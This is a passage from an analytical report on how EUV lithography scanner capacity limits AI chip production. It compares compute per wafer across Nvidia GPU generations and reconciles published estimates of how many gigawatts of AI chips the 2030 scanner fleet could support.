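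High-NA's advantage in scanner time may shrink by then, because ASML plans to speed up its Low-NA scanners more than its High-NA ones. The High-NA model planned for 2029–2030 is rated at 195 or more wafers per hour, or 175 with stitching, while the Low-NA model planned for 2030–2031 should reach 300. If each High-NA exposure still replaces two Low-NA exposures, the newer High-NA machine would do the work of 1.3 Low-NA scanners, down from 1.6. The advantage would shrink very little for stitched wafers, because ASML expects to reduce the time that stitching adds.

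## How much AI compute does one wafer yield?

Scanners limit the number of wafers, but AI developers need operations per second. A wafer of Nvidia's Rubin processors (2026) has 8.8 times the peak speed of a wafer of its H100s (2022) when each chip uses the shortest number format it supports. When both use 16-bit numbers, the Rubin wafer is only twice as fast. It also draws 30 to 65% more power than the H100 wafer.

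### From wafer to working processors

The number of processors, or packages, from one wafer is

packages per wafer = dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield / dies per package

For Nvidia's B200, fernandovd assumes dies of about 800 mm² and an unusable 3 mm strip at the wafer's edge. The remaining 67,900 mm² equals the area of about 85 dies, but only 69 whole rectangular dies fit. At a 70% yield, 48 of them work, enough for 24 B200 packages with two dies each.

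This leaves out packaging failures, which destroy the good dies inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the packaging yield at 95 to 99% for the mature process TSMC used for the H100, and somewhat lower for the newer process used for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. At a 95% yield, about 23 of the 24 packages would work.

Die yield is much less certain. Epoch AI gives a range of 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, or 17 to 29 B200s per wafer before packaging losses. Yield is lowest for large dies. If defects occur at random with density D, the fraction of dies of area A that are defect-free is e^(−A × D). At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per cm², only 45% of 8 cm² dies would be defect-free.

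Nvidia can sell many imperfect dies. The full H100 die has 144 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), but the fastest version of the product uses only 132, according to Nvidia (2022). A die with a few broken SMs can therefore still become an H100. Yields also tend to rise as a node matures. An increase from 60% to 75% would raise chip output by a quarter without new scanners, but a fab can make that gain only once per node.

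### Number formats

AI processors spend most of their time multiplying and adding, and they do it faster with shorter numbers. The main formats are 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit floating point (FP16, FP8 and FP4). According to Nvidia, going from FP16 to FP8 halves the storage a number needs and doubles the speed. Shorter numbers are less precise, so the H100's software chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer of a neural network.

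Chipmakers quote peak speeds in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion FLOPS, and a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion. Real programs don't reach the quoted peaks.

Many headline figures also assume sparsity, where the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Sparsity doubles the H100's quoted speed. Rubin's headline figure is 50 PFLOPS in FP4, but Nvidia's specifications list that as sparse and give 35 PFLOPS for dense arithmetic, which skips nothing. The sparse figure has some practical use, because Nvidia describes a way for Rubin to create such zeros during one step of running a language model. But only dense figures allow a fair comparison between generations.

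| Chip | TSMC node | Logic dies | 16-bit TFLOPS | 8-bit TFLOPS | FP4 TFLOPS | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | N7 | 1 × 826 mm² | 312 | 624 | – | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 4N | 1 × 814 mm² | 989 | 1,978 | – | 700 W |
| B200 (2024) | 4NP | 2 × about 800 mm² | about 2,500 | about 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 W |
| Rubin (2026) | N3P | 2 × about 800 mm² | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,800–2,300 W |
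| Google TPU v7 | 3 or 5 nm class | not published | – | about 4,550 | – | – |

The A100's 8-bit figure is for integers because the chip doesn't support FP8. The A100's die size comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, and its power figure comes from Zhang's *H100 white paper*. Rubin's die size comes from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), and its node comes from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. The power figures for the other Nvidia chips come from fernandovd.

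The B200 figures are the least directly sourced. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin's 35 PFLOPS is 3.5 times Blackwell's speed, which implies 10 PFLOPS for Blackwell, though fernandovd uses 9. The 8-bit and 16-bit values assume that speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, as it does on the H100.

### Compute per wafer by generation

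The dies in all four Nvidia chips are close to the largest a scanner can print in one field, and they differ in area by only about 3%. The next table therefore uses the same assumptions for each chip: 69 dies per wafer, a 70% yield and no packaging losses.

| Chip | Packages per wafer | 16-bit PFLOPS | 8-bit PFLOPS | FP4 PFLOPS | Kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 48 | 15 | 30 | – | 19 |
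| H100 | 48 | 48 | 96 | – | 34 |
| B200 | 24 | 60 | 121 | 242 | 29 |
| Rubin | 24 | 97 | 423 | 845 | 43–56 |

A B200 package has two and a half times the 16-bit speed of an H100, but a wafer of B200s yields only 26% more compute than a wafer of H100s because each B200 uses twice as much silicon. Rubin Ultra is due in the second half of 2027. According to Lockwood, who cites a keynote by Nvidia's chief executive, it will have four full-size dies and a headline speed of 100 PFLOPS in FP4. Both figures are double Rubin's, so a wafer of either chip yields the same FP4 compute.

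The table probably overstates Rubin's compute per wafer a little. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean analysis of the chip, explains that Nvidia moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate small dies. This made room for more SMs on the two main dies, but the small dies also take up wafer area. Nvidia counts 12 chips in each Rubin package. Two are the main dies and eight are stacks of HBM, which leaves two others. Rubin is also the first of these chips on a 3 nm node, where yields may still be below 70%. If the yield were 60% instead of 70%, all of Rubin's figures would be 14% lower.

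Google doesn't publish the die area of its TPUs, so their compute per wafer is a guess. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates the TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. If each TPU v7 uses two full-size dies, a wafer yields as much 8-bit compute as 56 H100s, slightly less than the 61 from a wafer of B200s. If it uses less silicon, a wafer would yield more compute. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in number and doubled in compute between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the average TPU shipped became about a fifth faster.

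### Where the growth came from

With die area fixed, compute per wafer can grow through more transistors per die, a faster clock, a design that gets more operations out of each transistor, or number formats with fewer bits. The table splits the change from each generation to the next into these four factors, using transistor counts from Wccftech and Nvidia and clock speeds from Zhang and valley.town.

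| Factor | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin | A100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per die | 1.48 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 3.1 |
| Clock speed | 1.26 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 16-bit operations per transistor per clock cycle | 1.70 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| Gain from shorter numbers | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| All four multiplied | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 28 |

Shorter numbers contributed more than any other factor, and they contributed all of it since the H100. (Nvidia advertised a sixfold gain from A100 to H100, but that compares 16-bit speed on the old chip with 8-bit speed on the new one. The A100 could already do 8-bit integer arithmetic at double speed, so the gain is 3.2 on equal terms.)

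The third row falls below 1 after the H100 because Nvidia has been devoting transistors to low-precision arithmetic. Rubin's FP4 speed is 3.5 times the B200's because it has 40% more SMs, each SM does twice as many FP4 operations per cycle, and the clock is 25% faster. Its 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times the B200's. 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit on the H100 and more than four times as fast on Rubin.

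Holding the number format fixed therefore slows the growth of compute per wafer considerably:

| Format | A100 to Rubin (6 years) | Per year | H100 to Rubin (4 years) | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.4 times | 36% | 2.0 times | 19% |
| 8-bit | 14 times | 55% | 4.4 times | 45% |
| Shortest in the table | 28 times | 74% | 8.8 times | 72% |

Which row to use depends on what the chips are for. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a ten-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell needs. If that's accurate, the 16-bit row badly understates progress in training, but the projection comes from the company selling the chips and covers only one model.

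Memory speed, rather than arithmetic, is often the limit when running a language model, because the model produces its answer one token at a time and the chip has to fetch data from HBM for each token. An H100 reads 3 terabytes per second and a Rubin reads 19 to 22, depending on the Nvidia page. Per logic wafer, memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 in four years, or 34 to 38% a year.

The 8-bit row seems the best single choice for forecasts, since it lies between the extremes and Epoch AI also compares chips by 8-bit performance. But growth of 45% a year is probably too high for the years after Rubin. Nvidia achieved much of that gain by letting 16-bit performance lag, and it can't make many more shifts that large. Going below 4 bits would leave only a handful of possible values for each number.

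So far, AI compute has grown more from using more wafers than from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In that period, Nvidia's sales moved mostly from the H100's generation to the B200's, which gives only 26% more 8-bit compute per wafer. Spending on logic wafers for the main American AI chips rose 2.3-fold, from $3.1 billion in 2024 to $7.0 billion in 2025, which accounts for most of that year's growth in compute.

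### What new nodes add

TSMC states the benefits of each new node as a gain in density and either a gain in speed at the same power or a cut in power at the same speed. A designer can't get both the full speed gain and the full power cut.

| Step | Density | Speed | Or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | about 60% more logic | 18% faster | about a third less |
| N3E to N2 | 15% more for mixed chips, 20% for logic | 10–15% faster | 25–30% less |
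| N2P to A16 | up to 10% more | 8–10% faster | 15–20% less |
| N2 to A14 | over 20% more logic | up to 15% faster | up to 30% less |

The N2 row comes from siliconeposh.vercel.app, an anonymous site. N2P is an improved N2. The table's figures are marketing figures for favourable cases, but they show that density gains have become much smaller since N3.

The density of a whole chip rises less than the density of its logic because memory cells now hardly shrink. SRAM, the standard on-chip memory, stores each bit in six transistors, which must match closely for the cell to hold its value. Smaller transistors vary more, and a chip with hundreds of millions of cells can tolerate very few failures. Designers have also packed these cells as tightly as they could for decades, so many of the layout changes that still shrink logic would save little space in memory. On N3E, TSMC's densest memory cell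 covers 0.021 µm², the same as on N5. If logic fills half a chip and nothing else shrinks, 60% denser logic makes the chip only 23% denser.

This affects AI processors less than that example suggests. The H100's main cache holds 50 megabytes, and its 400 million cells would cover about 8 mm² at 0.021 µm² each. That is 1% of the die, though the circuits that read and write the cells add to that. Rubin has 62% more transistors than the B200 on about the same area, which is close to the density gain TSMC claims for logic. Moving the communication circuits off the main dies probably helped, since they also shrink poorly.

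Chipmakers can also fit more transistors on a die without moving to a new node. Each B200 die has 30% more transistors than the H100 die, although both use versions of TSMC's 5 nm technology.

### Compute per exposure

Newer nodes also need more EUV exposures, so a ceiling based on scanners depends on compute per exposure:

compute per exposure = compute per wafer / EUV exposures per wafer

The series starts with the H100 because TSMC made the A100 without EUV, on its 7 nm DUV process, according to TechPowerUp. The table uses 15 exposures for 4N and 4NP. N3P is a slightly shrunken N3E, so the table uses N3E's range of 19 to 22 for it.

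| Chip | Exposures per wafer | 16-bit PFLOPS per exposure | 8-bit PFLOPS per exposure | Shortest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| B200 | 15 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Rubin | 19 | 5.1 | 22 | 44 |
| Rubin | 22 | 4.4 | 19 | 38 |

Rubin delivers more compute per exposure than the B200 in every format. In 16-bit, its advantage is 60% per wafer but 9 to 26% per exposure, because its wafers need more exposures. In FP4, it delivers at least 2.4 times as much compute per exposure. On N3B, with 25 exposures, the same chip would have delivered slightly less 16-bit compute per exposure than the B200. These figures exclude the exposures needed to make HBM, which increase with memory capacity. A wafer of H100s needs 3.9 terabytes of HBM, and a wafer of Rubins needs 7.

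Most of Rubin's gain comes from its design, so it is weak evidence of whether the node itself was worth the extra exposures. TSMC's figures for N2, 15% higher density and 10 to 15% higher speed, imply roughly 27 to 32% more compute per wafer for the same design. N2 therefore improves compute per exposure if it needs fewer than about 24 or 25 exposures, compared with 19 on N3E. At the lower published estimate of 20 to 22 exposures, the gain is 9 to 26%. At the higher estimate of 25 to 30, the result ranges from no gain to a 20% loss.

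The same calculation gives A16 about 20% more compute per wafer than N2P, so A16 can use up to 20% more exposures without lowering compute per exposure. A14 could use up to 38% more exposures than N2, but only for a chip made entirely of logic. If the exposure counts of these two nodes follow ASML's forecast for 2030, most of the growth in compute per exposure will have to come from chip designers.

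(A node that loses on this measure can still be worth building, because it saves electricity and other chipmaking equipment. It would just make a shortage of scanners worse.)

### Gigawatts and operations

Many forecasts measure AI chips in gigawatts because electricity is easier to count than operations. The two are related by

compute per wafer = power per wafer × compute per unit of power

A hotter chip raises the first factor and a more efficient chip raises the second.

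| Chip | Kilowatts per wafer | 16-bit TFLOPS per watt | TFLOPS per watt, shortest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| H100 | 34 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| B200 | 29 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| Rubin | 43–56 | 1.7–2.2 | 15–19 |

Power per wafer fell by 14% from the H100 to the B200, because each B200 die draws 600 W, compared with 700 W for each H100 die. Compute per wafer still rose. Rubin's power per wafer is 50 to 90% higher than the B200's, while its 16-bit efficiency is nearly the same and may have fallen.

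Over the whole series, 16-bit compute per wafer grew by a factor of 6.4. Power per wafer grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9 and compute per watt by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8, so higher power accounts for about half of the growth. Cooling and power delivery limit how long power per wafer can keep rising.

fernandovd finds a much larger gain in efficiency, about fifteenfold from the H100 to Rubin. That calculation compares the H100's dense 16-bit speed with Rubin's sparse FP4 speed, even though the H100 also supports FP8. With dense figures and each chip's shortest format, the gain is between 5 and 7 times.

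Power per wafer also depends on how operators run the chips. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and power rises roughly with the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so the last few percent of speed take a lot of electricity. Nvidia claims that its MaxLPS system lets a data centre install up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply with little loss of performance. With MaxLPS, 100 megawatts is enough for 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kW for each one including its share of the other equipment. The Rubins from one wafer then need 60 kW, compared with 85 kW without the 40% gain. Better power management would therefore reduce by 29% the gigawatts of data centre capacity that a given number of scanners can fill with chips, although the chips would do almost the same work.

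A ceiling in gigawatts therefore applies only to the chip it was calculated for. Patel, for example, assumes about 2 million EUV exposures for a gigawatt of Rubin chips. A forecaster converting that ceiling into operations has to use Rubin's efficiency as well. Combining Rubin's power per wafer with the B200's efficiency gives 360 to 460 FP4 PFLOPS per wafer, about half the correct figure of 845.

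## How many gigawatts of AI chips could the scanners support?

The EUV scanners working in 2030 could probably support 270 to 430 gigawatts (GW) of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else, or 80 to 130 GW if AI chips got 30% of their exposures. Published estimates vary more widely. Dylan Patel estimates that making a gigawatt of AI chips occupies 3.5 scanners for a year, so a fleet of 700 could support 200 GW a year. fernandovd's figures work out to 0.43 scanners per gigawatt, which would let the same fleet support 1,600 GW. The energy research firm Enverus expects only 25 GW in 2030, but it is forecasting how much the industry will make, not the most the scanners could support.

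### Patel's 200 gigawatts

Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. In a March 2026 interview, he listed the wafers needed to fill a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips.

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Exposures (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 15 | 0.09 |
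| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.8 | 0.81 |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2.00 |

Patel gave the wafer counts, the 20 exposures per wafer at 3 nm and the total of about 2 million exposures. The 15 exposures per wafer at 5 nm is the usual count, and the 4.8 per DRAM wafer comes from dividing the remaining exposures by the number of DRAM wafers. ASML put the DRAM average at five in 2025, which is close to 4.8, so the total is consistent with its parts.

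At 75 wafers per hour and 90% uptime, 2 million exposures a year require 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. He starts with a fleet of 250 to 300 scanners and adds 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and so on up to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 scanners per gigawatt gives 200 GW a year.

He also compares the cost of a gigawatt of data centre, about $50 billion, with the $1.2 billion cost of the scanners needed to make its chips. Even a much higher scanner price would therefore add little to the cost of AI compute.

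Scanners alone would not be enough to produce the 200 GW of AI chips, which would take 11 million 3 nm wafers and 34 million DRAM wafers a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world made at most 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm for 2025 products, and ASML expected about 20 million DRAM wafer starts for all uses that year.

### The Terafab calculations

In March 2026 Elon Musk announced Terafab, a planned chip complex in Texas that would supply his companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. He wants it to make a terawatt (1,000 GW) of AI chips a year. According to Sherwood News' *Musk's Terafab might be his most technically difficult challenge yet*, Musk puts the world's present output at about 20 GW a year. Several analysts worked out what a terawatt would require, and dividing their results by 1,000 gives the requirements for one gigawatt.

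fernandovd starts from an Nvidia rack that holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and draws 120 kW, or 1.67 kW per GPU. A terawatt then means 600 million GPUs. At roughly 25 GPUs per wafer, they need 24 million wafers. CPUs and networking chips raise the total to between 25 and 30 million, and the lithography calculation uses 28 million:

28 million wafers × 15 exposures / 1.64 million exposures per scanner = 256 scanners

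These 256 scanners are for 28 million wafers, which include an allowance for logic chips other than GPUs. The GPUs account for 24 million of those wafers and would need about 220 scanners, though the post describes all 256 as the requirement for GPUs alone.

Adding memory and everything else brings the total to "something like 700 million" exposures, or 430 scanners, but fernandovd doesn't show how the number rises from 420 million to 700 million. Later, fernandovd sketches a more realistic Terafab making 50 to 100 GW a year with 80 to 160 scanners, or 1.6 per gigawatt. At the post's earlier ratio of 0.43 per gigawatt, 21 to 43 scanners would be enough.

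Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein also estimated that a terawatt of AI chips would take 25.1 million logic wafers and 15.8 million HBM wafers a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*. Their estimate is useful mainly for its memory figure.

The HBM figure only makes sense as a monthly rate. Bernstein converts the wafers into as many as 358 fabs, each starting 50,000 wafers a month, for a total of 17.9 million a month. Logic accounts for 2.1 million of that, leaving 15.8 million a month for HBM, or 190 million a year. Wallstreetcn's *Bernstein "Pours Cold Water"* (2026) reports Bernstein's range as 7 to 18 million wafer starts a month, mostly for HBM, which is consistent with a monthly figure.

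Because of this error, Tom's Hardware concludes that nine DRAM fabs with 150,000 wafer starts a month could supply the HBM before yield losses, when it would take 105 such fabs.

The top of Bernstein's range is therefore 25,000 logic wafers and 190,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt. The logic figure is less than half of Patel's, but the DRAM figure is only 12% higher than Patel's. If the bottom of the range includes about as many logic wafers, only 60,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt remain. Bernstein calls the calculation very rough, and it omits networking chips.

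Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* gives a much larger figure of 12,600 scanners for the logic fabs alone, or 70 years of ASML's output. That figure includes DUV scanners and assumes 126 fabs, each with 100 lithography machines and 20,000 wafer starts a month. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer and Patel's rate, each fab would need only about eight EUV scanners, or roughly 1,000 for all 126.

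### The eightfold gap between Patel and fernandovd

The next table breaks the gap between the two estimates into factors. All quantities are per gigawatt, except the two that say otherwise.

| Quantity | Patel | fernandovd | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 61,000 | 28,000 | 2.2 |
| EUV exposures per logic wafer | 19.5 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Exposures for logic | 1.19 million | 0.42 million | 2.8 |
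| Exposures for memory and the rest | 0.81 million | 0.28 million | 2.9 |
| All exposures | 2.0 million | 0.7 million | 2.9 |
| Exposures per scanner per year | 0.59 million | 1.64 million | 2.8 |
| Scanners | 3.4 | 0.43 | 7.9 |

Patel's estimate uses 2.9 times as many exposures per gigawatt and 2.8 times fewer exposures per scanner, so it requires 7.9 times as many scanners per gigawatt.

The evidence favours Patel's figure for exposures per scanner. A sensible ceiling for the fleet at the end of 2025 was 0.5 to 0.8 million exposures per scanner a year. Combining fernandovd's exposure count with Patel's scanner speed gives 1.2 scanners per gigawatt of AI chips.

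Soon after the interview, SemiWiki forum user nl objected in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* to Patel's figure of 75 wafers per hour. ASML rates its recent models at about 165 to 220 wafers per hour, two to three times as fast, so nl argued that the ceiling could be 400 to 500 GW instead of 200. The user also asked whether a higher dose or multi-patterning might explain the difference in speed. Multi-patterning can't, because Patel's 20 exposures already count every pass. A higher dose explains some of the difference, and older machines and idle time explain much of the rest.

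Other estimates of real throughput are also far below ASML's ratings. Chen infers less than 100 wafers per hour from the size of an order SK hynix placed in March 2026. An older SemiAnalysis article says ten EUV scanners could handle about 15,000 N3 wafers a month. At 25 exposures per wafer, as on N3B, that is 450,000 exposures per scanner a year, a quarter less than Patel now assumes.

The two figures for exposures per logic wafer differ by a factor of 1.3, but both can be right because Rubin uses a 3 nm process and Blackwell a 5 nm class process. The wafer counts are harder to reconcile. The Rubin chips from one wafer draw 50 to 90% more power than the B200s from one wafer, so a gigawatt of Rubins should take fewer wafers, yet Patel's count for Rubin is more than twice the count for B200s.

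### Does a gigawatt need 55,000 wafers at 3 nm?

A wafer provides 24 Rubins at a 70% yield, so the number of wafers needed for a gigawatt depends on how much power we assign to each Rubin. The lower of the two data-centre figures in the table assumes the operator uses Nvidia's MaxLPS system.

| Power per Rubin | Rubins per gigawatt | GPU wafers at 70% yield | Yield at which the GPUs alone need 55,000 wafers |
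|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 kW (chip only) | 556,000 | 23,000 | 29% |
| 2.3 kW (chip only) | 435,000 | 18,000 | 23% |
| 2.5 kW (with data centre) | 400,000 | 17,000 | 21% |
| 3.5 kW (with data centre) | 286,000 | 12,000 | 15% |

At a normal yield, 55,000 wafers would provide 1.3 million Rubin GPUs. If these shared one gigawatt, each could draw only about 760 W, including its share of the power for everything else in the building, compared with 700 W for a 2022 H100 alone.

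Some of the 55,000 wafers must be for other chips. Patel says that by the end of 2026 most of the chips in the Rubin family will be on 3 nm, including CPUs, switches and network chips. In Bernstein's figures, the CPUs take 12% as many wafers as the GPUs. If we assume, much more generously, that the other chips together take as many wafers as the GPUs, the yields in the last column double, to between 30% and 59%.

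The top of that range is believable for a new process, although Nvidia can sell many dies with a few defects. But it requires counting the wafers of all the other chips while counting only the GPUs' power towards the gigawatt. The other chips draw power too, and if they use as much silicon as the GPUs, they must take up a noticeable part of the gigawatt, which leaves power for fewer GPUs.

So 55,000 wafers would be right only with a poor yield, a very large amount of other 3 nm silicon, and a definition of a gigawatt that excludes most of the overhead. Patel might also be counting chips that customers order as spares or don't install in the same year. SemiAnalysis has much better information about wafer orders than outsiders do, and sells such data, so it may have a reason for the number that it hasn't published.

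About 25,000 logic wafers per gigawatt seems more likely. Bernstein gives the same figure and fernandovd a similar one, and it leaves room for other chips besides the Rubins, which take 12,000 to 23,000 wafers. At 20 exposures each, the 25,000 wafers need 0.5 million exposures, and Patel's DRAM wafers add 0.8 million. The total of 1.3 million would occupy 2.2 scanners for a year at Patel's speed. Fully loaded fabs might manage 0.5 to 0.8 million exposures per scanner a year, which would put the requirement between 2.6 and 1.6 scanners.

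Memory accounts for about 60% of the exposures in this estimate and most of the remaining uncertainty. If a gigawatt needed only 60,000 DRAM wafers, as the bottom of Bernstein's range may imply, the total would fall to 0.8 million exposures and the requirement to 1.3 scanners. Patel and Bernstein, at the top of its range, both give a far higher number, but neither has published a full derivation, and they might share sources.

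### Enverus's 25 gigawatts

Enverus sells data and research to energy companies and their investors. In June 2026 its research arm projected that AI chip production would grow from 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. The press release, *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026), also says that AI used 20 to 25% of the world's EUV exposures in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030.

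AI's share of exposures accounts for more than half of the eightfold gap between this projection and Patel's ceiling. If AI gets 30% of the exposures instead of all of them, Patel's ceiling falls from 200 GW to 60 GW, which is still 2.4 times Enverus's base case and 1.7 times the top of its range.

Idle scanners could explain most of the remaining gap. If scanners in 2030 still averaged 350,000 exposures a year, as they did in 2025, the 60 GW estimate would fall to 36 GW. Scanners delivered during 2030 will also contribute almost nothing to that year's chips. Excluding the last 100 of Patel's 700 machines lowers the estimate further, to 31 GW, which is well within Enverus's range. Enverus may have reached its range differently. Its full report is available only to subscribers, and the press release gives neither the size of the fleet nor the exposures per gigawatt.

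Using the 2025 average for 2030 would make sense only if something other than scanners held back production. Enverus does name advanced packaging as the main bottleneck for now. But its analyst argues elsewhere that scanners set the limit. In Kearl, in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*, ASML's deliveries cap the number of AI chips, since phones, cars and other products have already claimed the existing capacity. If that is right, fabs should keep their scanners much busier than in 2025, and 25 GW is too low. (The article also calls each scanner a "multi-billion-dollar" machine, though even the most expensive cost about $400 million.)

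The projection is also hard to reconcile with current production. Musk already puts the world's output at 20 GW a year, and Patel expects data centres in America alone to add about 20 GW of capacity in 2026. Enverus may be counting only the power of the chips, while Musk and Patel include more of the data centre. If all three are measuring the same thing, Enverus's base case allows growth of only a quarter in four years.

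Haubert's figure for 2025 provides a rough test of the exposures per gigawatt. Scanners made an estimated 76 to 129 million exposures for that year's products. If 20 to 25% of those were for AI, that comes to 15 to 32 million exposures.

| Exposures per gigawatt | AI chips supported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2.0 million (Patel) | 8–16 GW |
| 1.3 million (estimate above) | 12–25 GW |
| 0.7 million (fernandovd) | 22–46 GW |

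AI chip sales were growing fast, so world output in 2025 was presumably well below the 20 GW that Musk gave in March 2026. fernandovd's number is therefore too low, unless Enverus greatly overstates AI's share. Patel's fits best, and 1.3 million is possible only near the bottom of its range. This is some evidence that a gigawatt takes more silicon than the Rubin specifications suggest, but it is weak because Enverus doesn't explain how it measured the share, and Blackwell-generation chips, which made up much of the output in 2025, don't need the same wafers as Rubin.

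### The ceiling with ASML's later plans

In the interview, Patel expected ASML to build only a little over 100 EUV scanners a year by the end of the decade, even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML now plans to reach that level in 2028, delivering 110 scanners and perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

These plans hardly change the answer for 2030. With 110 deliveries a year from 2028, the fleet reaches 700 scanners at the end of 2029 and 810 at the end of 2030. Installation takes months, so output in 2030 depends on the 700. Patel's estimate of the fleet size is right for 2030, though he starts from fewer scanners and includes that year's deliveries.

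| Fleet | Scanners | GW at 3.4 scanners per GW (Patel) | GW at 2.2 | GW at 0.43 (fernandovd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029, 85 deliveries a year from 2027 | 650 | 192 | 295 | 1,520 |
| End of 2029, 110 a year from 2028 | 700 | 207 | 318 | 1,640 |
| End of 2029, 30% more every year | 733 | 217 | 333 | 1,720 |
| End of 2030, 110 a year from 2028 | 810 | 240 | 368 | 1,900 |

All these figures assume that every scanner is used for AI chips. A dozen extra machines in 2028 would add only 4 GW at Patel's ratio. The ceiling for 2030 changes by about an eighth depending on the delivery plan, but by half depending on whether one uses Patel's ratio or 2.2.

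Patel also leaves out improvements in scanner speed. New machines and upgrades should raise the average scanner's speed by about 30% between the end of 2025 and the end of 2029. If 75 wafers per hour was right for the 2025 fleet, and the scanners are still printing Rubins, the 700 scanners could then support 270 GW instead of 207. But ASML expects the average number of exposures per logic wafer to rise by nearly 30% over the same period, which would cancel most of the gain. The estimate of 270 to 430 GW at the start of this section leaves out both effects. It is based on 700 scanners, 0.5 to 0.8 million exposures each, and 1.3 million exposures per gigawatt.

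### Altman's gigawatt a week

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt of compute a week in 2030, or 52 GW a year. At Patel's ratio, this would take 176 scanners, a quarter of the fleet. Patel finds that share reasonable because he expects OpenAI to have access to about 25% of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026.

OpenAI's 25% in 2026 is a share of one company's AI chips, while its 25% in 2030 would be a share of everything the world's EUV scanners can print, including chips for phones and PCs. If AI gets 30% of the exposures, Patel's ceiling for all AI chips is 62 GW, and OpenAI's 52 GW would be 84% of that. For 52 GW to be a quarter of all AI chips, the industry would have to make 208 GW, which by Patel's arithmetic would take every EUV scanner in the world.

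OpenAI's 52 GW target looks less extreme at 2.2 scanners per gigawatt, where it would take 114 scanners, or 16% of the fleet. If AI chips took 30% of EUV exposures, OpenAI would still need 55% of all AI chips. For OpenAI to reach 52 GW with a quarter of all AI chips, AI would have to take about 65% of exposures, two to three times its share in 2025. Under Enverus's forecast the target is impossible, since 52 GW is twice the base case for the whole world.

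Scanner supply therefore doesn't rule out one company adding a gigawatt a week. But that supply makes it very unlikely that several companies could each add that much in 2030, unless a gigawatt needs far fewer exposures than Patel and Bernstein think.

### Musk's terawatt a year

Making a terawatt of AI chips a year would take about 3,400 scanners at Patel's ratio, or 2,200 at 2.2 scanners per gigawatt. ASML has built fewer than 400 EUV scanners so far. At 110 a year, it would need 31 years to build 3,400 or 20 years to build 2,200, with none left for any other customer.

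fernandovd's 430 scanners are the lowest estimate, and even that is more than half of the expected fleet at the end of 2030. fernandovd concludes that Terafab can't reach a terawatt within a decade. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has talked with Musk about the project and also has doubts about its feasibility, according to IO+'s *Elon Musk's Terafab puts the chip sector under pressure* (2026).

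Musk has set no date, and fernandovd considers a more lenient reading in which a terawatt means the amount of computation a terawatt of today's chips can do. If chips do 10 to 30 times as much work per watt in ten years, 30 to 100 GW of them could match that. fernandovd estimates that making them would take 14 to 43 scanners. At 2.2 scanners per gigawatt, it would take 66 to 220, or up to two years of ASML's output at the rate planned for 2028. One very rich customer could conceivably buy that many over a decade, but the chips would draw no more than a tenth of the power Musk announced.

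## When do scanners, rather than something else, limit AI chips?

Scanners will probably start to limit the output of leading-edge chips in 2028. In 2026 the tighter limits are memory and cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers install their machines. Even when scanners run short, AI chip output can grow faster than total wafer output as long as chipmakers keep shifting capacity from phone and PC chips to AI chips. In 2025 such shifts could in principle have increased AI's use of advanced logic wafers about eightfold. By 2026 the possible further increase was probably between twofold and fourfold.

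### When a ceiling binds

An AI accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging in nearly fixed proportions, so the scarcest of them limits how many accelerators can be built. If packaging is the scarcest, extra scanners do not increase that number.

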